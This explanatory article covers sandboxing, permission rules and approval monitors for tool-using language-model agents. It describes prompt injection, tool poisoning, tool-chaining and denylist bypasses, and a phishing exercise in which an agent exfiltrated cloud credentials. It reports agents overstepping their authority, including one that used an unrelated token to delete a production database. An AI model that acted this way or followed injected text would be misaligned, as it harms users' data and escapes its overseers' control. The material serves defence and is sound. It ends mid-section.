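# Sandboxing and access controls for language-model tool execution

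## How a model's tool call is carried out

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or send a message by itself. When an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT seems to do these things, other software does them in response to a request in the model's output. This request, called a tool call, names a tool (such as a shell, a browser, a database query or an email function) and gives the arguments to run it with. The harness is the program around the model that reads tool calls, has them run and returns the results to the model. An agent is a model and its harness working through a task over repeated tool calls. Many agents also need a place to run code, ideally a sandbox, which is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact.

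The companies that sell the models describe this division of labour similarly. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's tooling, says the model only proposes a call. Ordinary software always sits between the proposal and its execution, and it contains most of the safeguards. Much of the recent progress in agents may also have come from this software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing the software around the model without changing the model itself.

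### A spreadsheet, a chart and an email

For example, a user might upload a spreadsheet, `sales.xlsx`, and ask an agent to chart monthly revenue and email the chart to a colleague, Sam. The harness gives the model three tools. `shell` runs a command in a sandbox, `view_image` fetches a picture from that sandbox, and `send_email` runs on the application's own server and uses the user's mail account. The agent could plausibly complete the task in four tool calls.

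| Tool call | What carries it out | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| `shell`: print the column names and first five rows of `sales.xlsx` | Sandbox | Text: columns `month` and `revenue`, five rows |
| `shell`: write `chart.py` and run it | Sandbox | Text: exit code 0, `chart.png` saved |
| `view_image`: `chart.png` | Harness, reading from the sandbox | An image of the chart |
| `send_email`: to `sam@example.com`, attach `chart.png` | Application's server | Text: `sent` |

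After the last result, the model tells the user that the chart has been sent. OpenAI publishes a worked example similar to the first half of this process, in which a Python script in a sandbox without network access adds up three amounts from a CSV file and writes the total, 60, to a new file.

### The loop, step by step

The loop starts when the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. The definitions become text in the model's context. Anthropic builds a special system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context) from them, and OpenAI injects them into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. Because they take up space in the context and are billed as input, OpenAI offers a way to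 load rarely used tools only when the model needs them. It also suggests that developers make fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. The code behind a tool stays out of the context, so nothing the model receives shows whether `send_email` really sends a message or only writes it to a log.

The model then generates output as usual, and some of it takes the form of a call. For the last step of the spreadsheet job that might look like this:

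```json
{"id": "call_04", "name": "send_email",
 "input": {"to": "sam@example.com",
           "subject": "Monthly revenue",
           "attachment": "chart.png"}}
```

A model produces a tool call as text, which the provider's software extracts from the rest of the output. Training makes models better at producing these calls. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, including a shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalents that developers write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the tool's schema. Without strict mode, OpenAI promises only a best effort to match it.

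Next, the harness checks the call. It looks up the tool's name, reads the arguments and applies its permission policy, the rules that determine whether it allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The sample handler in OpenAI's guide raises an error for any function name it does not recognise. A schema check of this sort catches little besides malformed calls. For example, it can confirm that `to` contains text, but not that the address belongs to Sam.

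If the call passes, the harness sends it to the component that runs it. In OpenAI's hosted version, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the Responses API forwards a shell command to a sandbox and streams the output back while the command runs. The model can ask for several commands in one step, and the API runs them side by side in separate sessions. This would be most useful for jobs that involve many files, such as a dozen spreadsheets.

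The tool result is whatever the call returns, which may be text, an image, a file or an error. The harness attaches the ID of the original call, so that results from parallel calls do not get mixed up, and adds the result to the conversation. Long output may need trimming first. In Xu and colleagues' design, the model sets a cap for each command, and the API keeps the beginning and end of the output and marks how much it dropped from the middle. OpenAI's guide *Shell* advises developers to preserve the output of failed commands. If `chart.py` crashes because a plotting library is missing, the model can use the error message to try something else.

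Then the model runs again with the original request, its own call and the result in its context, and produces either another call or a final answer. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents this cycle as a short algorithm. At turn *t*, the model generates a call *a<sub>t</sub>* from the prompt and the history. If the call is `finish`, the loop ends. Otherwise the sandbox executes *a<sub>t</sub>* and returns an observation *obs<sub>t</sub>*, the harness appends the pair to the history, and *t* increases by one, until it reaches a maximum *T*. Commercial loops have similar limits. When Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and the model reaches the cap, the API returns the unfinished turn, and the developer can send it back to continue.

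Because everything is appended to a single history, a tool result reaches the model through the same context as the user's request. A sentence hidden in a cell of `sales.xlsx` would arrive that way. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user's or operator's wishes.

Cheng and colleagues compared seven models from 2025, with and without a sandbox, on six kinds of task outside programming. With the sandbox, GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8 to 97.9, while the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0 to 32.5 on the same problems. Cheng and colleagues call the gains for strong models consistent across domains, which seems overstated, since GPT-5 dropped from 55.8 to 49.0 in biomedicine. They also found that models used up to eight times fewer tokens, the word fragments in which providers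 measure and bill text, when long documents were stored as files in the sandbox instead of pasted into the prompt. This result applies more directly to spreadsheets, because an agent with a shell can likewise pull only the rows it needs from `sales.xlsx`.

### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

When the sandbox runs `python chart.py`, it starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but it has to go through the kernel to open `sales.xlsx`, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to files, the network and hardware. Each request from a process to the kernel is a system call. The kernel is a good place to enforce rules because they then apply whatever language the script is in and however it is written. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on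 this. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every child process that a command starts, so `chart.py` can't get around them by launching another program.

A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the system, including its own file tree and list of running programs. Its system calls still go to the kernel of the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. Because containers share this kernel, they start quickly and use few resources, but any code inside them can try to exploit a flaw in it.

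A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. System calls from `chart.py` go to that kernel, and an attacker who took it over would still have to break through the layer that simulates the hardware. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest of the ways to isolate Claude Code. The extra kernel uses memory and adds start-up time, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few emulated devices, are meant to reduce both.

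### Whether a call may run, and what it can reach

Authorisation determines whether a call may run, and isolation limits what the code can reach while it is running. Anthropic separates the two for Claude Code, and OpenAI does the same for its own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes an approval policy from a sandbox mode.

User approval does not replace isolation. Suppose a user asks a model to chart the sales figures in a spreadsheet and approves the command `python chart.py`. The script it runs could be two hundred lines long and could read the user's private letters as easily as the sales figures, and few people will check. Isolation limits the harm. If the sandbox holds only the spreadsheet and has no network connection, a bad script has little to read and no way to send it out.

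The `send_email` tool, by contrast, is meant to reach the outside world. It runs outside the sandbox and holds a credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service) for the user's mail account. Even a flawless sandbox around `chart.py` would not stop the agent from mailing the chart to a competitor. Preventing that would require a check on the `send_email` call itself.

The sandbox and the approval prompts depend on each other. Under Codex's standard preset, the agent edits files and runs commands inside the working directory without asking, but requests approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The sandbox's boundary therefore determines when the user is prompted. Claude Code has a setting that turns off permission prompts. Anthropic tells people to use it only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary around the whole program, because the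 system then relies on that boundary for protection. Codex has a flag that removes both controls, which OpenAI labels "not recommended".

### Who supplies the sandbox

Code that a model writes can run on the model provider's machines, the application developer's machines, or the user's computer. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three, with different defaults.

| Where the code runs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
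|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Code execution tool: a container with no internet access. Claude Code cloud sessions: a virtual machine with an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with all others refused) | Hosted shell: a container with no outbound network by default. Agents API sandbox: outbound network on by default |
| Application developer | Client tools such as `bash`, run in whatever environment the developer provides | Local shell mode, or a self-hosted environment for the Agents API |
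| User's computer | Claude Code: optional operating-system sandbox for shell commands | Codex: operating-system sandbox by default, with no network and writes only in the workspace |

Provider-hosted execution requires the least work from the developer. With Anthropic's code execution tool, the API normally runs every command and passes the output to the model within a single request, so the developer doesn't handle the call. Anthropic explains that each request gets a new container unless the developer passes back the ID of an earlier one, so a `chart.png` that an agent created in one request could be missing in the next.

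A developer who moved the spreadsheet job from OpenAI's hosted shell to its Agents API and kept every default would give `chart.py` a network connection it did not have before, and could easily miss the change. The script only draws a chart, so it has no need for the connection, which the developer can turn off with one setting.

Developers who supply their own environment control its files, software and private network access, but they are also responsible for isolating it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes client tools, which run in the developer's application. For `bash`, Anthropic supplies the schema and the trained model, but this arrangement does not force the developer to sandbox the commands. OpenAI's guide to the shell tool warns developers to "always sandbox execution". Developers can also rent a sandbox from a specialist. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026)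 lists nine companies as partners, including Cloudflare, E2B and Modal.

The party that runs the harness does not have to supply the sandbox. In the Agents API, OpenAI always runs the harness, but commands can run in OpenAI's sandbox, in a Docker container or on a laptop. An agent that only calls outside services can work without any environment, according to *Architecture*, OpenAI's guide to the API. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library, the developer's application runs the harness, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*.

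Running an agent on the user's own computer usually carries the most risk, because the user's documents and saved passwords are stored there. Codex turns its sandbox on by default. Claude Code leaves that choice to the user or the user's employer, and its built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while its tools for reading and editing files run directly on the host. Users can isolate those tools too by running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine. Even when tools run locally, with or without a sandbox, any rows the model reads from the spreadsheet are sent to the model provider's servers.

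### Tools from elsewhere: the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers, so developers don't have to rewrite a tool such as `send_email` for each application. A mail company could publish one MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard could send mail through it. The application creates a client for each server it connects to (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client sends a request with an ID, and the server returns a result or an error with the same ID. The harness adds the server's tools to its list of definitions and passes the model's calls along, so the model calls these tools the same way it calls any others.

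A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is often a small program on the user's own machine. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the standard began with one desktop application communicating with a local process through its input and output streams. Other servers are remote services that the client reaches over HTTP. A local server gets its credentials from its environment on the machine, while the protocol has an authorisation framework for HTTP connections.

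Where a server runs determines whether any sandbox applies to it. If a Claude Code user turns on only the built-in shell sandbox, a local mail server still runs directly on the host with whatever access its process has. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, outside any sandbox the user or developer sets up, so the harness can control only which calls it makes and what data it sends. Even that control may depend on accurate information from the server. Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call to a tool labeled destructive, but the server supplies that label, and leaving it off would not trigger the rule.

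## The risks of giving a model tools

A model without tools can cause harm only through what people do with its words. A model with a shell and an email account can also cause harm directly, through its own errors or because someone tricks it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three groups. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outsider may attack the agent through its tools, files or network connections. Any of these could disrupt a task such as charting `sales.xlsx` and emailing the chart to Sam.

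| Source of harm | What could happen | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| User's mistake | The user tells the agent to send Sam the whole workbook, forgetting that it has a hidden sheet of salaries | Leaked data |
| User's misuse | An employee who is about to leave has the agent mail the customer list to a private address | Leaked data |
| Model's unrequested action | After drawing the chart, the agent tidies the folder and deletes the only copy of last year's figures | Deleted files |
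| Model's unrequested action | `chart.py` keeps running out of memory, and the agent rents ever larger machines to run it | Money and computing power |
| Outside attacker | A cell contains instructions to email every customer a false invoice, and the model follows them | Messages sent in the user's name |

Real incidents don't always fit one category of risk, because a user's mistake can lead to a harmful action by the agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website when it began destroying the live one, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, and as a result the automation failed to distinguish real systems from duplicates it could safely delete.

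### Actions nobody asked for

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether agents do more than the user wanted. They call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a place they have marked as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. Every task is harmless, and an agent can finish it without overstepping.

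In one scenario, a user casually asks for help tidying a folder of five files. The folder holds two junk files, two project files, and `.env.old`, which is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five. An ordinary capability test would have scored this as a success because the junk was gone.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials across four coding agents and six models. They logged shell commands and calls to the agents' built-in file tools, compared the files before and after each run, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had overstepped.

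A smaller pilot used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when it didn't. Omitting the statement also raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

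Qu and colleagues are mainly concerned with what this means for measurement, though it might also suggest that users should always spell out the limits. A test that lists the limits in the prompt shows whether an agent can follow a list, but most real requests leave the agent to infer the limits. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In the pilot, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. The 17.1-point gap is therefore closer to an upper bound, for tasks where the wording matters a lot, than to a typical gap.

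The harness made a larger difference in the full benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which is built to prompt the user before continuing. These runs had the permission gate switched off, so they don't show how often a user who reads each approval prompt would suffer a loss. The rates may also be somewhat high, because a human reviewer who rechecked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the ones the rules had flagged. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

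Research on permissions has mostly focused on attackers. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control dealt with agents doing more than they were asked in response to harmless requests.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on a Friday in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses. The coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent ran into a credential that did not match, it searched for another, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's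 hosting provider. That single request took nine seconds and deleted the production database along with the backups on the same volume. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both agree that the token had far more access than its purpose required and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data, and it now keeps anything deleted through the API for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

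Crane also published what the post calls the agent's confession, in which the model listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the model deleted the volume, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. But Crane says the listed rules matched Cursor's documented system prompt and the project's own rules, which prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. If so, the model had a relevant instruction in its context and deleted the volume anyway.

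### Why models follow instructions in data

Prompt injection works because a model reads everything in one context. In the spreadsheet job, the harness records which characters came from the user and which came from `sales.xlsx`. It can label them, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight. But the model processes the labels as input, in the same way as the text they describe.

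Database developers largely solved a similar problem. A program can send a database a fixed query and, separately, the value to search for. If somebody types a command into the search box, the database treats it as a value and never runs it. Language models have no separate channel for data. They also can't ignore every instruction in a file, because users often want them to follow some. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following its README file.

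Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party add-ons. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a main goal. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system that lets programs share memory that should be separate. The agents' configuration files often contain warnings about prompt injection, but these warnings are only input to the model, so later text can override them.

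Training has nevertheless made prompt injection much harder. Anthropic reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. When the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them, the success rate was around 5–6%.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. The result depends heavily on how Anthropic rounded *p*.

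| *p* on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.06% | 5.8% |
| 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 0.15% | 13.9% |

All of these values round to 0.1% except the last, which is the point where rounding moves to 0.2%. The formula gives nearly twice the reported figure at exactly 0.1% and matches it at 0.06%. The two published rates are therefore compatible with independent attempts, but they are too coarse to show that the attempts were independent.

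The actual success rate is also likely to differ from the formula's prediction, in either direction. An attacker who learns from failures should do better than predicted. But the rates are averages, and the weaknesses may be concentrated in a few situations. Suppose that attacks succeed on 2% of attempts in 5% of the test situations and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 4.3%, because most of the repeated attacks are made in situations where they never succeed.

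The 100-attempt figure is probably more relevant for an agent that reads files from strangers, since an attacker can send another spreadsheet with almost no effort. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and its rates may not hold for later ones.

### The confused deputy

A successful injection does damage because the agent can do things the attacker can't. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy.

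*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user who is not permitted to use it, and can do so because the agent itself is permitted. For example, an employee might ask a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, the employee has got around the restriction without breaking into anything.

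In this example, a legitimate user gives the order, but with prompt injection it comes from whoever wrote the text the agent reads. The author of a malicious cell in `sales.xlsx` cannot log in to the user's mail account, but the agent can send mail from that account.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a longer case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

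1. The user's request requires only reading.
2. The agent opens a message from a stranger, which contains a request to make a payment.
3. It passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction to reading.
4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service checks the credential and pays.

The service handled the final call correctly. It can check who is calling, but nothing in the call shows that a stranger's email prompted it. Investigators have the same difficulty afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, the log of such an attack shows only a successful, authorised call.

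Older confused deputies were predictable, because a fixed program responds to the same input in the same way and an engineer can read its code to find out how. An agent's decision to make a payment depends on the wording of everything in its context and can change from one run to the next.

### Poisoned tools and dangerous combinations

Malicious instructions can arrive in tool descriptions as well as tool results, since both enter the model's context. With an MCP server, someone else writes those descriptions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) defines tool poisoning as an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description to manipulate the model. For example, if the user adds a currency converter before charting the sales, its description might tell the model to read the user's saved passwords and include them in the "notes" argument of each conversion. The converter's code could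 be ordinary. In principle, the attack could work even if the model never calls the converter, because a description can also contain instructions for using other tools, such as to copy every email to an extra address.

A server can also be harmless when the user installs it and become harmful later, which security researchers call a rug pull. If the tool runs locally, users can guard against this by keeping a version they have inspected, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time.

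Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, made an early attempt to measure how common such problems are. They collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers, then dropped projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which left 583. An automated code scanner found general security vulnerabilities in 42 of these, or 7.2%. They also reported a 5.5% rate of tool poisoning, which is likewise not a share of all 1,899 servers.

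The most common problem was a credential left in the published files, which Hasan and colleagues found in 3.6% of servers. Some of these credentials were in valid formats for OpenAI and Google keys. Anyone who copies a live key can run up charges on its owner's account, so a careless tool developer can lose money even if no agent is involved.

The figure for tool poisoning is based on much less data. The specialised scanner needed each server installed and running, so Hasan and colleagues drew a random sample of 83 servers and managed to scan 73. The scanner flagged four of them (5.5%), which Hasan and colleagues describe as cases of potential poisoning. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The scanner also checks only tool descriptions, not code. While installing the servers by hand, the researchers found problems it had missed, including a note-taking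 server that required access to the whole disk.

A server can be dangerous even when its developers are honest and each tool looks reasonable by itself. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs shell commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden term such as `rm`, the command for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that contains `rm`, then run it with `execute_command`. The filter allows this because the command contains only the script's name.

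Ordinary code analysis misses flaws that arise only when a model or a user calls one tool after another, because neither tool's code refers to the other. Zha and colleagues built a system that looks for such chains and ran it on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of them involving chains of tools.

These are automated reports, and most remain unconfirmed. Zha and colleagues checked 150 of them, from 100 servers, by trying to reproduce the effect in a sandbox. They succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. For those 19, they also ran the last tool without the earlier steps, and the effect never occurred. This is good evidence that the combination caused the harm, although 20 chains from 100 servers are a poor guide to how common such flaws are overall.

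### When the attack comes through the user

Defences against prompt injection often depend on noticing that an agent has departed from what its user wanted. This did not help in an internal exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, because the user unknowingly gave the agent the malicious instruction. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up steps, but one step asked Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then tried it 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24. A real thief might have used such credentials to copy company data or rent computers at the company's expense.

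Anthropic explains that its model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent. Here the employee had supplied the instruction, so Claude's actions matched what the user asked for. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That seems too generous, because sending an encoded credentials file to an unfamiliar server is odd whoever asks for it, and a careful contractor might have questioned it. A check on the action itself could have flagged the transfer.

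The 24 of 25 result shows how reliably one prompt worked after it had fooled one person, not how often phishing succeeds in general. It is not comparable with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, which comes from a benchmark with many different attacks. Anthropic concluded that the attack could only have been stopped by limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection and denying the agent access to the credentials file.

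The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Employees shared it on Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack messages. The team added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

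## Deciding which tool calls may run

A harness can decide whether to allow a tool call using fixed rules, a person's approval, a second model's judgment, or a record of where the call's arguments came from. These methods differ in how many harmful calls they block and how much useful work they prevent.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Most coding agents let users write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user, and a deny rule refuses the call. Someone who wants the sales chart might give Claude Code these rules, in which `Bash` is the name of the shell tool and an asterisk stands for any text:

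```json
"deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"],
"ask":   ["Bash(rm *)"],
"allow": ["Bash(python chart.py)"]
```

Suppose the model then requests `timeout 60 python chart.py && rm old.png`, which runs the script for at most a minute and, if it succeeds, deletes an old chart. Anthropic's documentation on permissions implies the following steps:

1. Claude Code splits the command at `&&` into two parts.
2. It strips `timeout 60` from the first part, because `timeout` only runs another command. This leaves `python chart.py`.
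3. It compares both parts with the deny rules. Neither is a `git push`. If either had matched, Claude Code would have refused the whole command.
4. It compares both parts with the ask rules. `rm old.png` matches, so Claude Code prompts the user, even though an allow rule covers the other part.

If no ask rule had matched, Claude Code would have checked the allow rules. A command can run without a prompt only if every part of it passes. The ask rule still applies if the user later adds an allow rule for `rm`, because Claude Code always checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

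Docker's *Permissions* gives a different order for its agent, which checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask. A call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore prompts the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt in Docker's agent. Someone who copied rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose a prompt without noticing.

Because the harness enforces these rules, nothing in the model's context can change them. But a shell rule matches only the text of a command, not what a script does. A rule that denies access to `payroll.xlsx` applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to some familiar shell commands, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for that purpose.

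### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

A denylist, or list of forbidden commands, blocks only what its author thought of, and an operating system usually offers many ways to produce the same effect. To measure how much this matters in practice, Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode.

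The lists don't state their purpose, so Chen and Lin inferred it. If a list blocks at least one command that reads a certain file, they assume that its author wanted to prevent anyone from reading that file. They call the list fragile for that operation if some other command can still do it. For each operation, the rate they report is

fragile lists ÷ all lists that block the operation at least partly.

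ShellSieve, a tool built to find the gaps, gives a language model the documentation for each command on a standard Linux system and prompts it to identify which of seven file operations the command can perform: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, or changing its permissions or owner. ShellSieve then runs each suggestion in a sandbox and keeps it only if the effect occurs. To test reading, for example, it plants a file containing a random marker and checks whether the marker appears in the output.

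Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Rashidi's review mistakenly attributes this range to the class of bypass. ShellSieve confirmed each gap by exploiting it, and there are probably others that the model missed.

The inferred purpose is less certain, since some authors may have left a command off the list because their project needs it. Chen and Lin propose this as one cause of fragility, and note that commands able to perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that perform only one. But a command that does more things has more lists it could get past, so this comparison is weak evidence of what the authors intended. Chen and Lin have better evidence that authors did not know about some commands, because for most operations, the less widely used a command was, the more likely it was to get past a list.

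Closing the gaps would take a lot of work for some operations. On average, a list meant to block file reads would need 217 more commands, one meant to block deletion would need 54, and one meant to block permission changes would need only 3. Even a complete list would cover only one machine, and only until someone installed new software on it.

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and controls the commands that the agent proposes. A denylist should do better against ordinary mistakes, because models mostly write commands in their common form. It's less dependable when a model responds to a refusal by trying another way to finish the job. With an allowlist, a forgotten command leads to a prompt instead of a loss, but the user has more decisions to make.

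### Approval by people

Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. On their own, these numbers are weak evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many, although people often cite them as such. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

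In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated checker, which blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to calculate how often the testers and auto mode stopped the same commands.

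| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer with access to a company's live database might read more carefully. But the true figure for ordinary users could be several times higher than 13.6% and still be poor. People seem to do better when the question is worth their attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual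 permission requests.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands inside the sandbox's boundary no longer needed approval. This figure measures interruptions, and the harm prevented depends on how well the sandbox contains the commands. But the decline among the testers suggests that people would judge prompts better if they saw fewer of them.

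Users also find riskier ways to reduce approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed every Python or Node.js script, which in practice permits almost anything.

### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action should go ahead. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without review. For the rest, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons at length before making a final decision. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to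 do.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect its decision, and a malicious cell in `sales.xlsx` never reaches it. A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions before the main model reads them.

Auto mode's classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions in a test on 52 real cases, most of which an Anthropic employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

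In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of important systems. The tester study does not contradict this advice, because most of the human review in that study was not careful.

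OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would otherwise have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way forward after four of the refusals, and only three actions reached a person. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real examples. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands and that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

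Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Claude Code now uses automated approval by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

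### Permissions that expire with a subtask

A rule or approval that permits a tool call often outlasts the reason for it. An agent that needs the email tool once, to send a chart, usually keeps access to it for the rest of the session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions when their purpose ends.

PORTICO relies on a task contract, written in advance, that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each permission and what is always forbidden. For the spreadsheet job it might work like this:

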